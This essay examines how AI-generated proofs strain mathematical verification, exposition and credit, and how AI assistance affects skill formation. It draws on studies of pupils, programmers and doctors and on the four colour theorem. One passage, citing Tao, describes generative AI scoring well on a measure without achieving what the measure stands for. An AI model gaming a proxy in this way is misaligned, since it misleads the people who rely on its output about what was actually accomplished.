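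Experts verify proofs by reading them, and proof assistants verify them step by step. AI speeds up the second method by translating ordinary proofs into Lean or a similar language. When AI generates proofs quickly and they aren't translated, they pile up waiting for experts to read them. A public database of problems posed by Paul Erdős holds dozens of AI-generated proofs. Tao thinks many of them are correct, but no expert has volunteered to check a substantial number of them, and several of the people who submitted them said they weren't qualified to do so. According to Bessis, OpenAI also could not tell which of its solutions to First Proof's first round were correct, and unpaid academics helped to sort them out.

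Exposition has traditionally been the author's job. AI systems write quickly and with nearly flawless grammar, but Tao finds that they often dwell on trivial steps and hurry past or even obscure the new idea. They also tend to leave out how a result relates to earlier work. When verification outpaces exposition, a field collects results that are certainly true but nobody can explain. Tao wrote in August 2026 that this might soon happen with a major result.

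Tao thinks a proof can be too polished to learn from. A human author who struggled with a step usually leaves signs of it, such as an apologetic remark, an unusually careful lemma or a change of notation. Readers can use these signs to see where to slow down. An AI system that polishes the text can remove them along with the typos, making the difficult steps look as easy as the routine ones. When he was young, Tao covered a page of a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain with frustrated notes. Struggling through such papers taught him how Bourgain thought, and he eventually sought them out.

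That example comes from an exceptionally able reader, and we don't know how many other students gave up on Bourgain. Readers also don't need accidental traces if somebody deliberately marks the hard step. A human author can do that from memory. An AI system could try, but it may have difficulty with different steps than its readers do. AlphaProof, for example, had no apparent trouble with remainders modulo a composite number, which Venkatesh finds a strain to work with.

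Editors and referees, most of them unpaid, begin a proof's acceptance, and other mathematicians complete it by using the result in their own work. Tao expects AI to help journals screen out submissions with missing references or incoherent arguments, much as plagiarism software does now, but he doesn't believe it can replace referees. Referees are already scarce, and Weinreich notes that editors often struggle to find even one for a great paper. Referees also rely on an assumption of good faith that fails for machine authors. Andrew Blumberg, one of the mathematicians behind First Proof, told Michael Harris for the Boston Review essay "Knowledge Collapse" that colleagues tend to assume a working mathematician wrote a proof in good faith, because a reputation is at stake. A machine has no reputation to lose and can produce wrong proofs endlessly.

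Canonicalization takes the longest and, in Tao's view, is worth the most. Researchers and textbook authors restate a result in its natural generality, replace its first proof with the right one and connect it to neighbouring results. He expects AI to help least here, because the work requires a broad consensus. If results are published too fast for anyone to canonicalize them, people outside mathematics lose out as well. The Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026) describes a July 2026 lecture in which Tao said that engineers and physicists take their mathematics from textbooks and won't search recent journals. AI systems learned much of their mathematics from the same textbooks.

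Some of these queues began before modern AI. Tao mentions the growing volume of papers, the increasing length of major proofs and the strain on referees. He expects these problems to get much worse if AI can do a reasonable share of research tasks at a reasonable cost, and if journals and universities don't adapt. With the proofs of autumn 2026, AI has largely met the first condition.

### What a machine check leaves to people

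Mathematicians learn only part of what they want to know about a new result from a kernel check. In *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) distinguish three layers of checking. As the number of claims rises, the effort required changes differently for each layer.

| Layer | Question | Who settles it | Cost as claims multiply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid derivation | Does every step follow? | A kernel | Falls towards zero |
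| Statement fidelity | Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians asked? | An expert who knows the subject and the formal language | Stays about the same per claim |
| Significance | Is the result new, and does it matter? | The research community | Rises |

A failure of statement fidelity can be hard to spot. According to the Kepler conjecture, no arrangement of equal spheres fills more than π/√18 of space, or about 74%. Thomas Hales led the project that formalized a proof of it. Kallel and El Louadi describe a detail that another researcher noticed in 2017. Inside a ball of radius r a packing can do slightly better than 74% because of what happens at the edge, so the bound has an error term:

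density ≤ π/√18 + c/r

Hales had shown that each packing has some constant c, but the intended statement needs one c for all packings. The difference matters for how big the ball has to be. If c = 5 works for every packing, a radius of 500 brings the error down to one percentage point for all of them. But if each packing has its own c, there may be no radius large enough for all. A kernel will accept a correct proof of either statement.

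People who read a proof line by line often catch problems with its statement along the way, because they can't follow the argument without understanding what it is about. Kallel and El Louadi argue that machine checking removes this safeguard along with the line-by-line reading. Somebody now has to examine the statement separately, without the benefit of learning a new technique from the proof.

Kallel and El Louadi trace the argument to a debate among computer scientists and philosophers. In 1979 Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that theorems become reliable through a social process, in which many people read, doubt, simplify, teach and use them. They thought nobody would do that for a long mechanical proof that a computer program works, so such proofs could never earn the same trust. James Fetzer added in 1988 that formal verification relates one formal object to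 another, so it can't show that a formal description matches the physical machine. Kallel and El Louadi apply Fetzer's point to mathematics, where verification can't show that a formal statement matches the question as mathematicians understand it.

Suppose someone wants a program to check that a formal statement S means the same as an informal question Q. The program can compare only formal objects, so somebody must first write Q in formal language, as S′. Someone must then check that S′ means the same as Q, which is the original problem, and writing another version S″ would only raise it again. This regress ends when a person judges that one of the formal statements captures what mathematicians meant.

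Kallel and El Louadi's conclusion that no tool can perform this step is too strong. A kernel can compare only formal objects, but a language model can compare ordinary English with Lean code. It may do this badly, and nobody can prove that it does it well, but both are true of human experts too. Experiments could measure how often each is wrong. The regress does show that no formal derivation can replace this judgement. Mathematicians also remain the final authority on what they meant by their own questions.

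AI can also shorten the human's part of the work. Kallel and El Louadi counted 218 home-made definitions in the statement files for a set of OpenAI proofs from August 2026, and a reader has to compare each with its standard meaning. A machine can sometimes make that comparison formally. Suppose a file calls a whole number even if it leaves no remainder when divided by 2, while Mathlib calls it even if it is some number added to itself. One line of Lean proves that the two definitions agree:

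`example (n : ℕ) : Even n ↔ n % 2 = 0 := Nat.even_iff`

A reader who trusts Mathlib no longer has to check the home-made definition. Somebody had to judge Mathlib's definition, but everyone who uses the library can rely on that one judgement. So even if a person must always make the final decision, it can take less work. The regress also applies only to statement fidelity, so it gives no reason to think that an AI system couldn't explain a proof.

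### A backlog in numbers

Kallel and El Louadi compare the rate at which machines produce certified claims with the rate at which experts can audit them. Their model covers only audits of statement fidelity, and the version below extends it to digestion. It also uses g for a number of results, whereas they use g for a cost.

Let g be the number of verified results that reach a field each month. Let H be the hours its experts can spend on digestion each month, and a the hours they need to digest one result. The experts digest H/a results a month, so as long as some results are waiting, the backlog changes each month by

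g − H/a

In a hypothetical field, g = 40 new results appear each month, experts have H = 1,200 hours a month to digest them (for example, 100 people with 12 hours each), and each result takes a = 60 hours. The experts digest 1,200/60 = 20 results a month, so the backlog grows by 20 a month and reaches 240 after a year. If better explanations then halve a to 30 hours, the experts digest 40 results a month and the backlog stops growing, but the 240 results from the first year remain. To clear them within two years, the experts would have to digest 50 results a month, which requires reducing a to 24 hours.

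Halving a helps only once, while cheaper computing can keep raising g. If g doubles to 80 and then to 160, a has to fall from 30 hours to 15 and then to 7.5 just to keep the backlog level. At some point people can't take in a hard idea any faster. Some of the reduction in a may also be illusory, because readers who finish an over-polished proof in half the time by skimming the difficult step haven't digested it.

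A field doesn't have to digest every result. Suppose only half of the 40 results are worth digesting. At 60 hours each, the experts could keep up with those 20 if they knew which ones they were. But sorting all 40 at 2 hours each takes 80 of the 1,200 hours. The remaining 1,120 hours are enough to digest about 18.7 results, so the backlog of worthwhile ones grows by about 1.3 a month. With g = 600, sorting takes all 1,200 hours and nobody digests anything. Even mathematicians who would never let an AI system referee a paper therefore have a reason to want one to sort the results.

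The number of expert hours can also change. Kallel and El Louadi treat it as fixed only over a period of years, because they expect formal skills to spread among mathematicians over decades. Expert hours could rise sooner, because many people who could digest proofs now spend their time looking for them. Weinreich opposes all use of AI in mathematics but agrees that mathematicians who no longer write papers will have more time. If the 100 experts in the example gave 24 hours a month instead of 12, the backlog would stop growing without any change in a.

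In the model, a routine lemma and a theorem that opens up a subject each count as one result, and results don't affect one another. In practice, one good idea may explain ten results at once, which lowers a, while a result that rests on other undigested results takes longer to digest, so a backlog can make itself worse. Neither Tao nor Kallel and El Louadi measure H or a for any field. The unread proofs in the Erdős database show that queues exist, but their future growth rate is still a forecast. Much depends on how many hours people choose to spend understanding proofs, which depends in turn on what they get in return.

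### Why theorems earned the credit

Mathematicians have long rewarded one another mainly for proving theorems. *Math after AI* (2026) says this is practical because solving an open problem is the easiest way to verify that someone has done work that is both new and interesting. With luck, the solution also contains a method that others can use. Bessis calls this system of rewards the theorem economy. People could hardly prove a famous conjecture without inventing new concepts, so the proof was good evidence that they had invented some. But under this system, definitions earned no credit and expository work counted against its author.

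Bessis uses his own career as an example. He thinks a pair of definitions is the most innovative part of one of his algebra preprints, but he never submitted the preprint to a journal. His reputation came from another paper, which used one of those definitions to settle a well-known conjecture. He once announced a theorem on the last slide of a conference talk, hoping that a younger mathematician would work it out in full. He now thinks that was a mistake, because he had already received the credit by announcing the theorem, and nobody had a reason to write the proof. Thurston thought mathematicians abandoned foliations because of a similar lack of credit.

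The number of solved problems is thus a proxy for what people want but can't easily count. Tao quotes the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." He gives two reasons why AI is especially likely to have this effect. Generative AI optimizes for output that looks satisfactory, so it is unusually good at doing well on a measure without achieving what the measure stands for. And AI companies profit from achievements they can demonstrate and advertise, which are often the same ones that mathematicians have used as proxies.

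Suppose people solve ten open problems in a year, and nine of the solutions bring a new method. The number of solved problems is then a good estimate of the number of new methods. The next year people do the same, and machines solve another 90 problems by search, with nine of those solutions also bringing a new method. Solved problems have risen tenfold but new methods have only doubled, so the share of solutions that bring a new method has fallen from 90% to 18%.

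The invented field is still better off, with nine more methods than before. Goodhart's law explains why the count stops being informative, but it doesn't imply that understanding falls. Understanding would fall only if people stopped doing the work that the count used to reward, or turned to different problems. Commelin, Jamnik and colleagues (2026) warn of the second possibility in *Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI*, arguing that the capabilities of new tools could come to determine which problems mathematicians regard as significant.

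### The sphere-packing dispute

In early 2026 an AI company finished a project that a group of mathematicians had been working on for almost two years. Maryna Viazovska proved in 2016 which arrangement of equal spheres is the densest in eight dimensions, and she won a Fields Medal in 2022. In 2024 she and Sidharth Hariharan, then an undergraduate on an exchange, began to formalize the proof in Lean. According to the Lean community's *The Sphere Packing Project*, Hariharan hoped to learn the mathematics from its creator. Several early-career researchers joined them, and volunteers later met every week to work on the project.

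In autumn 2025 the start-up Math, Inc. told Hariharan's team that its AI system, Gauss, had filled 30 gaps in the formal proof, including an integral the team had struggled with for months. The company contributed some of this work and then stopped communicating. On 30 January 2026 its chief executive told Hariharan that Gauss had finished the eight-dimensional proof. Hariharan's team had meant part of the formalization to be a student's thesis. In Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work*, Auguste Poiroux, who helped launch the company, said that its small team couldn't improve Gauss and work on Hariharan's project at the same time, and that in the excitement they hadn't fully considered the consequences.

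Avigad (2026), in *Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, calls the formalization on its own "close to worthless" because mathematicians had never doubted Viazovska's theorem. The team had wanted to understand the proof better and to build libraries for later work. AI-generated proofs tend to be long and narrowly focused, and the project's leaders feared that nobody would have a reason to revise this one once the company had taken the credit. Avigad is Hariharan's doctoral adviser, so he is close to one side of the dispute.

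Bessis thinks that fear was justified. He uses the mathematician Alex Kontorovich's term "canonization" for turning a one-off formalization into general, reusable library code, which is roughly Tao's last stage carried out in Lean. If this work isn't rewarded, Bessis expects formal mathematics to split into Mathlib, which people can understand, and "Mathslop", theorems whose proofs no human has ever understood. He quotes Patrick Massot, an expert on formalization, who advised young people to choose less shiny projects that companies are less likely to destroy.

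The aftermath only partly fits this forecast. The project's maintainers checked Gauss's code, including whether it had changed any definitions, and then announced the result jointly with the company. According to Math, Inc.'s *Completing the Formal Proof of Higher-Dimensional Sphere Packing* (2026), Gauss reduced its code from a peak of 500,000 lines to about 200,000. The maintainers still wanted the code to be more general and modular before they merged it, and they invited volunteers to help. In April, Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues wrote up the project in *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (2026), whose seven authors include both Viazovska and Poiroux.

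People kept working on the code after a machine had finished first, but they had already spent two years on the project, and the joint announcement gave them some of the credit. The evidence against Bessis would be stronger if a group with no such stake cleaned up a machine's proof. Avigad thought it was too early to tell how well the collaboration would work.

### Proposals for rewarding digestion

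Harris argues that mathematicians can establish understanding only within a shared culture, where they freely give their reasons for others to use. He thinks a commercial substitute for that culture would be a form of knowledge collapse. The phrase also appears in a paper by the economist Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, whose model of excessive reliance on AI has a long-run equilibrium with no human knowledge left. Harris thinks a more immediately realistic danger for mathematics is that a flood of plausible machine-written papers could overwhelm peer review. Even if every paper had to include a formal proof, he adds, somebody would still have to decide whether the formal and readable versions express the same understanding. He offers no measurements, but such a flood would create the bottleneck at the acceptance stage that Tao predicts.

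The mathematician Daniel Litt reviewed First Proof's first round, held in February 2026, in his essay *Mathematics in the library of Babel*, which Bessis quotes at length. He estimated that the combined attempts had solved six to eight of the ten problems, and he expects AI to produce work comparable to the best few papers within a few years. But he found many of the correct solutions very poorly written. Their main ideas were often unclear, and the models seldom invented useful objects or terms as human authors do.

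In the second round, which used systems available to the public by late May, referees graded exposition as well as correctness. Seven of the ten problems still had at least one solution that passed, meaning it needed minor revisions at most. Although the rounds used different problems, and a referee's pass is weak evidence of how much other readers would learn, the writing seems to have improved in less than four months. If it keeps improving, each result should take less time to understand.

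Tao wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first to a proof and more for exposition, refereeing and canonicalization. He also proposes, as a rule of thumb, that authors shouldn't publish a result they can't explain in a clear, expert-level talk, even if a proof assistant has verified it. Every published result would then have at least one person who could explain it. Results that failed the test would still exist in repositories and on company websites, so the rule would make the backlog easier to see but wouldn't reduce it.

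Many mathematicians support at least part of this programme. In June 2026, a working group that included Harris published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which has more than 2,600 signatories and has been endorsed by the International Mathematical Union. The declaration warns that broader understanding of the field "may be permanently lost in the process of automation". It asks authors to disclose their use of AI and suggests that mathematical organizations could require human descriptions of central arguments that machines have found. It also concedes that mathematicians have no recognized role in AI companies' decisions. Bachman, in *The Leiden Declaration*, thinks it expresses mathematicians' values well but objects that its recommendations are more about preserving their culture.

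Kallel and El Louadi propose a new job for an expert who checks that a formal statement means what it should. They want journals to name and credit this expert, and institutions to pay for the work where they can. They also want developers to report how many problems their systems attempted and abandoned, so that institutions can estimate how many audits to expect.

Weinreich doubts that such work will ever carry much prestige. Checking many machine-written papers sounds boring, and companies will offer to automate that too. AI has already helped explain one result. After an AI system disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about polynomial maps, Tao posted a digestion of the counterexample and disclosed that it reported AI-generated explanations. Weinreich compares this role to a chess novice who plays two grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. The comparison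 fits someone who only relays text. But if Tao and his readers understood the explanation, then people had digested the result, even if an AI wrote the explanation.

Weinreich would reward understanding directly. Anyone who showed the command of a paper that we expect from its author could claim co-ownership of it, even after publication, and journals would set the standard. Weinreich admits that this would take immense amounts of time, because explaining a whole paper to a sceptical audience can fill a graduate course, but thinks the time would be well spent. Still, Weinreich thinks that no amount of reading can replace writing, because mathematicians understand best what they have written up themselves and need that experience to develop their ideas further.

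## What people stop learning when a tool does the work

The third step of the worry depends on claims about practice, such as Weinreich's view that reading can't replace writing. People who hand work to a machine save time now but may lose an ability they will need later. They lose it only if doing the work builds the ability and nothing else builds it equally well.

### What a failed attempt teaches

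Suppose a student knows Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes and wants to adapt it to primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, such as 5, 13 and 17. Euclid multiplied the known primes together and added 1. The student multiplies the known primes of this kind together with 4 and adds 1, hoping the result has a new prime factor of the same kind. Starting from 5 alone, this gives 21, which is 3 × 7, and both factors leave remainder 3. The attempt fails because multiplying two numbers that leave remainder 3 gives one that leaves remainder 1.

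A standard proof gets around this by doubling the product of the known primes, squaring the result and adding 1. Starting from 5, this gives 101, a new prime of the right kind. The method works in general because every prime factor of an even square plus 1 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. The student who got stuck at 21 knows why the proof needs the square, but someone who reads only the finished proof can check it without seeing this. That student will also be suspicious if a colleague tries the simple version for primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 3. It fails in the same way, since 3 × 7 + 1 is 22, or 2 × 11.

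An AI system could supply the finished proof in seconds. It could also point out the failure at 21, so the question is whether people learn as much from being shown a dead end as from finding it themselves.

In *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI*, the mathematician Moradifam (2026) sees both risks and benefits in AI. Moradifam thinks students learn what matters by trying an idea, getting stuck and trying again, and worries that they will confuse "exposure to a solution with ownership of an idea". A calculator harms pupils only if they get it before they understand place value. But Moradifam also expects mathematicians to spend the time they save on choosing problems, connecting ideas and judging what is deep. AI can also help people study advanced topics when no adviser in the subject is nearby.

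These two views conflict if the judgement mathematicians are supposed to spend their time exercising comes from the struggle they are giving up. Today's senior mathematicians acquired their judgement before the tools existed, so their success with AI can't show whether their students will acquire it too.

### Pupils who practised with a chatbot

Bastani and colleagues tested what happens to learning in a trial with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each session the pupils practised mathematics problems and then took an exam without any help. As the researchers explain in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, one group practised with GPT Base, a chat program similar to ChatGPT. A second group used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but had instructions, written with teachers' input, to give hints rather than answers. The third group had only notes and a textbook.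 Tech & Learning's *High School Math Students Used a GPT-4 AI Tutor. They Did Worse* gives the results relative to that third group:

| Group | Practice problems | Exam without help |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% better | 17% worse |
| GPT Tutor | 127% better | About the same |

If pupils without AI averaged 60 marks in the exam, a 17% reduction would put the GPT Base group at about 50. The GPT Tutor group's practice scores were more than twice those of the pupils without AI, but the group learned no more. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have ranked both AI groups above the pupils without AI.

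The trial was short, and the pupils took each exam straight after practising. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* describes four 90-minute sessions in about fifty classrooms. The researchers randomly assigned whole classrooms, according to The Hechinger Report, so the effective sample size is smaller than the number of pupils. But the random assignment makes the trial good evidence that easy access to answers can reduce learning, at least in the short run.

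Later work suggests that AI help can improve learning rather than leave it unchanged. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized experiment with more than 6,000 middle-school pupils. Some had to keep practising until they got three answers in a row right. This rule alone didn't improve their scores on a later test. Pupils who had both the rule and an AI tutor scored higher, mostly on material they had practised, though the gains were only marginally significant.

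In a smaller experiment that KQED describes, fewer than 200 Harvard physics students learned more than twice as much with an AI tutor as in their usual class, and in less time. The Turkish experiment instead compared an AI tutor with solving problems alone. So an AI tutor may be a good replacement for a lecture but a bad one for practice.

### Programmers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 experienced programmers to write two short programs with Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. None of them had used Trio before. Half could consult a chat assistant that could write the full solution, while the others had only web search and the instructions. Everyone had up to 35 minutes and then took a quiz without AI.

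The programmers with AI scored lower by 4.15 points out of 27, or 0.74 standard deviations. That is about 15% of the available points, although the paper says 17%. They weren't significantly faster either, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes composing questions. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. The gap appeared at every level of experience.

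Screen recordings suggest that the programmers without AI learned from their mistakes. The median programmer in that group ran into three errors, compared with one in the AI group, and their errors more often involved ideas specific to Trio. For example, Python warns when a program sets up a task but never waits for it to run, and the quiz tested that idea. The largest gap in scores was on questions about finding bugs, although Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned that comparison.

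Programmers who retyped the assistant's code by hand scored about the same as those who pasted it, so this routine work taught them little. A mathematician who has a machine copy out a long calculation may likewise lose little understanding, but is likely to lose more if the machine also finds out why the calculation went wrong.

Shen and Tamkin also sorted 24 of the 26 programmers with AI by how they had used it:

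| How they used the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |

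The first twelve people averaged 33% and the other twelve 69%. The average across all 24 was 51%, which implies that the programmers without AI averaged about 66%. Those who asked for explanations therefore seem to have lost nothing by using AI. But the groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own habits, so better or more curious programmers may have asked better questions.

### Experts who already have the skill

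People can also lose a skill they once had. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors use AI software that marks possible growths on the screen. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*. They compared examinations that 19 experienced doctors in Poland did without the software in the three months before and the three months after their centres introduced it. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after.

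This was a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have caused the fall. Zhou points out that the two groups of patients differed and that the study doesn't report how long the doctors spent looking. But the share of women dropped from 62% to 55%, and the doctors found adenomas more often in men, so that difference alone should have raised the detection rate.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of this kind of loss only in the Polish study. A newer trial by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, did not find such a loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors who worked without the software, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they used the software, 26.7% while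 they used it and 27.2% afterwards.

The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software, then fell to 36.3% without it. After Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, the first and last figures did not differ significantly. The software helped these doctors while it was on, but there was no clear sign that it had taught them anything. Three of the seven did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase, so the trial is weaker evidence about them.

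We can roughly compare the two studies by their odds ratios, where a value below 1 means doctors found less after using AI. The Polish estimate is 0.69, with a 95% range from 0.53 to 0.89. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, it is 0.93, with a range from 0.76 to 1.12. The Norwegian range excludes a loss as large as the Polish estimate but not a smaller one. We therefore don't know whether months of assistance weaken an expert's detection skill, and neither study covers years of assistance.

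Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a world champion at Go in March 2016. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) reports that professional players' decisions improved significantly afterward, perhaps partly because they began to make more novel moves. "AlphaGo made me realize that I must study Go more", one player said. The study compares periods rather than players with and without AI, because every professional was exposed to superhuman programs at about the same time.

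### When help replaces practice

Professional Go players can't use a program during a tournament game, so those who want to win have to remember and apply what they learned from it, much like the chess grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves. Shen and Tamkin, by contrast, told their programmers to finish as fast as they could and paid each a flat 150 dollars. Many of the programmers had no further use for Trio after the hour was over.

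Competitive programming offers some evidence on incentives. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users from 2018 to 2025 on Codeforces, a practice and contest website that doesn't enforce any limit on AI. Yao then checked who reached two international competitions that ban AI and supervise contestants in person. The patterns are consistent with qualifying rounds selecting people who use AI alongside practice, not as a substitute for it. The data are observational, so they can't show that the supervised contests caused anyone to practise differently.

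Harm therefore seems most likely when a tool supplies the answers, learners skip the errors they would have learned from, and nobody will later ask them to work without the tool. A doctoral student who faces an oral examination is like the Go player, while a researcher who needs one more theorem for a grant report is closer to the paid programmers.

None of these experiments tested research mathematicians. Experienced researchers have an advantage over pupils because they can tell when they haven't understood something. Heidari and Mohseni think such researchers lose little by asking AI for possible methods, provided they understand a method before adopting it. But research often takes experts into areas where they are beginners. A number theorist who needs a tool from probability is in much the same position as a programmer with seven years' experience who is learning Trio.

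Heidari and Mohseni recommend that newcomers do the skill-building parts of research without AI until senior colleagues judge them competent. That may be hard to enforce outside a classroom. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of participants assigned to the no-AI group used AI anyway, and about 25% still did in a second pilot with stricter warnings.

The evidence also covers only hours or months, whereas a mathematician trains for years. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that experiments can measure whether people acquire a skill, but only on a small scale, while companies' usage records cover huge numbers of people without showing what they learn. The paper does not claim that AI is already eroding learning on a large scale.

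### From one learner to a whole field

Mathematics can keep a skill that some individuals lose, but the field loses it if too few newcomers learn it to replace the people who leave. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents an economic model in which sensible individual choices can have that result.

In the model, a good decision requires general knowledge, which everyone can share, and knowledge of one's own situation. Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) illustrates this with investors, who need to know how shares and bonds work but also how much risk they can bear. People usually learn both at once. Acemoglu and colleagues then make four assumptions:

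- Someone who works on their own problem also adds a little to general knowledge, but gets no reward for it.
- Knowing one's own situation is useless without general knowledge.
- General knowledge goes out of date unless people renew it.
- AI gives accurate advice about a person's situation but adds nothing to general knowledge.

Better advice gives people less reason to make an effort. General knowledge then shrinks, which makes effort less rewarding still. The model measures general knowledge by its precision X, which is 1 divided by the variance of the community's best estimate, so a larger X means better knowledge. In each period, people's combined effort adds s to the precision, and changes in the world add D to the variance:

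next X = 1 / (1/(X + s) + D)

Suppose D = 0.1, X = 5 and s = 5. Then X + s is 10, the variance is 1/10 + 0.1 = 0.2, and the next X is 1/0.2 = 5 again. If AI advice leads people to put in less effort and s drops to 2, X falls to 4.1 in the next period and eventually settles at about 3.6.

That calculation keeps s fixed at 2, but in the model effort keeps falling as X falls. The outcome depends on the elasticity of effort, ε, which is roughly the percentage by which effort drops when the reward drops by 1%. When X is close to zero, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to X², so halving X cuts the effort needed to a quarter. The effort people actually make is proportional to X^(ε/2). If ε = 2, halving X only halves their effort, which is more than enough, and knowledge recovers. If ε = 6, their effort falls to an eighth and knowledge keeps shrinking towards zero.

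When ε is above 4, a community can keep its knowledge if it starts with enough, but sufficiently accurate AI leads to collapse from any starting point. When ε is below 4, knowledge still declines as AI becomes more accurate, but a small stock can recover. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) points out that summaries of the model often leave out the condition that ε must exceed 4 for collapse. That condition is demanding, since at ε = 4 a 10% cut in the reward would reduce effort by about a third (1 − 0.9⁴ = 34%). Acemoglu and colleagues' analysis is purely theoretical, and they don't estimate ε for any field.

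Mathematicians' effort may be less elastic than that, because many would work on problems for pleasure. Institutions can also require a minimum of effort. Acemoglu and colleagues cite the years of training that doctors must complete, and doctoral programmes could serve the same purpose. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model's cohorts are identical and never overlap, and argues that including older people who pass on knowledge would change its results about stability. Mathematics has such people, but they can preserve a technique only if somebody wants to learn it.

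The fourth assumption fits mathematics badly, as Acemoglu and colleagues recognize. They name formal proof checking as an area where AI can create new knowledge, because a program can verify the output. When they add a steady supply of machine-made general knowledge to the model, the stock of general knowledge no longer falls to zero. But in the model, everyone can use general knowledge immediately, which isn't true of a Lean proof that nobody can explain. The extension therefore eases the worry about running out of new theorems more than the worry about losing understanding.

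The lack of a reward in the model's first assumption may be the most useful part of the model for mathematics. Bessis and Thurston described the same lack of reward for explaining proofs. If AI removes the private reason to struggle with proofs, the explanations disappear too. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that this has happened on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, as people turned to AI for help. They also find that better sharing of what people learn always raises welfare in the model, which supports paying mathematicians to digest proofs.

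### Relying on an expert who isn't a person

Paulson asks why mathematicians who trust other people's work shouldn't also trust software. The same question applies to skills, since even a large loss of individual skill might not matter if a well-tested machine can do an expert's work.

Heidari and Mohseni reply, as they do about past losses of skill, that people can question a human expert, and add that they can hold the expert accountable. To those who say AI need only be reliable, they answer that reliability may be enough for knowledge, but science also aims at understanding.

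This reply is stronger against a machine that only gives verdicts than against one that can also explain proofs. If an AI system can explain a proof to anyone who asks, people may easily recover understanding that nobody currently holds. Heidari and Mohseni consider counting such a system as a member of the scientific community, but answer that its understanding would not be human understanding. That answer convinces only readers who already share their view of what science is for.

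Their practical argument doesn't require that view. As long as nobody can independently confirm that AI systems are reliable and pursue human aims, people need a way to check them that doesn't rely on those systems. They concede that this argument would be weaker if someone could prove that AI systems meet both conditions. Until then, a student who learns a proof from a machine can't ask anyone whether the explanation is right if nobody in the field understands the proof.

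## What computer-assisted proofs did to understanding in mathematics

Mathematicians have used theorems with unreadable machine proofs since 1976, long enough for some harm to understanding to show. If such proofs destroy insight, mathematicians should know less about map colouring or sphere packing than they did before a computer settled the famous question in each subject, or should at least have stopped learning more.

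### The four colour theorem

Four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries sharing a border have different colours. Francis Guthrie conjectured this in 1852. Mathematicians usually replace each country with a point and join two points if their countries share a border. They then add lines until every region between the lines is a triangle, since any colouring that works with the extra lines also works without them.

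If the theorem were false, there would be a smallest network that can't be coloured with four colours. The proof uses two ideas to show that no such network exists. An unavoidable set is a list of small arrangements of points, at least one of which occurs in every triangulated network. An arrangement is reducible if any network containing it can be four-coloured whenever all smaller networks can, which means it can't occur in a smallest counterexample. If every arrangement in an unavoidable set is reducible, there is no counterexample.

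Euler's formula gives a simple unavoidable set. For V points, E lines and F regions, V − E + F = 2. Each region has three sides and each line borders two regions, so 3F = 2E, and therefore E = 3V − 6. If d is the number of neighbours a point has, then adding up d over all points counts each line twice and gives 6V − 12. It follows that

sum of (6 − d) over all points = 12

Some point must therefore have fewer than six neighbours. Every point in a triangulated network with more than three points has at least three neighbours, so a point with three, four or five is unavoidable.

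A point with three neighbours is reducible because we can remove it, colour the rest, and put it back in a colour its neighbours don't use. Alfred Kempe found a trick for four neighbours in 1879. Suppose the neighbours are red, blue, green and yellow, in that order around the missing point. The red neighbour belongs to a connected patch of red and green points. If the green neighbour is not in that patch, swapping red and green throughout the patch frees red for the missing point. If it is, a path of red and green points joins the two neighbours and forms a loop with the missing point, separating the blue neighbour from the yellow one. The blue and yellow patch around the blue neighbour can't cross the loop, so swapping its colours frees blue.

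Kempe thought that two such swaps would also deal with five neighbours, but Percy Heawood showed in 1890 that the swaps can interfere with each other. Later mathematicians replaced the single point with larger arrangements, such as a diamond of four points with five neighbours each, which George Birkhoff proved reducible in 1913. Checking the diamond involves the ring of six points around it, which has 31 colourings if we ignore the names of the colours. A ring of 14 points, the largest that Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken needed, has 199,291.

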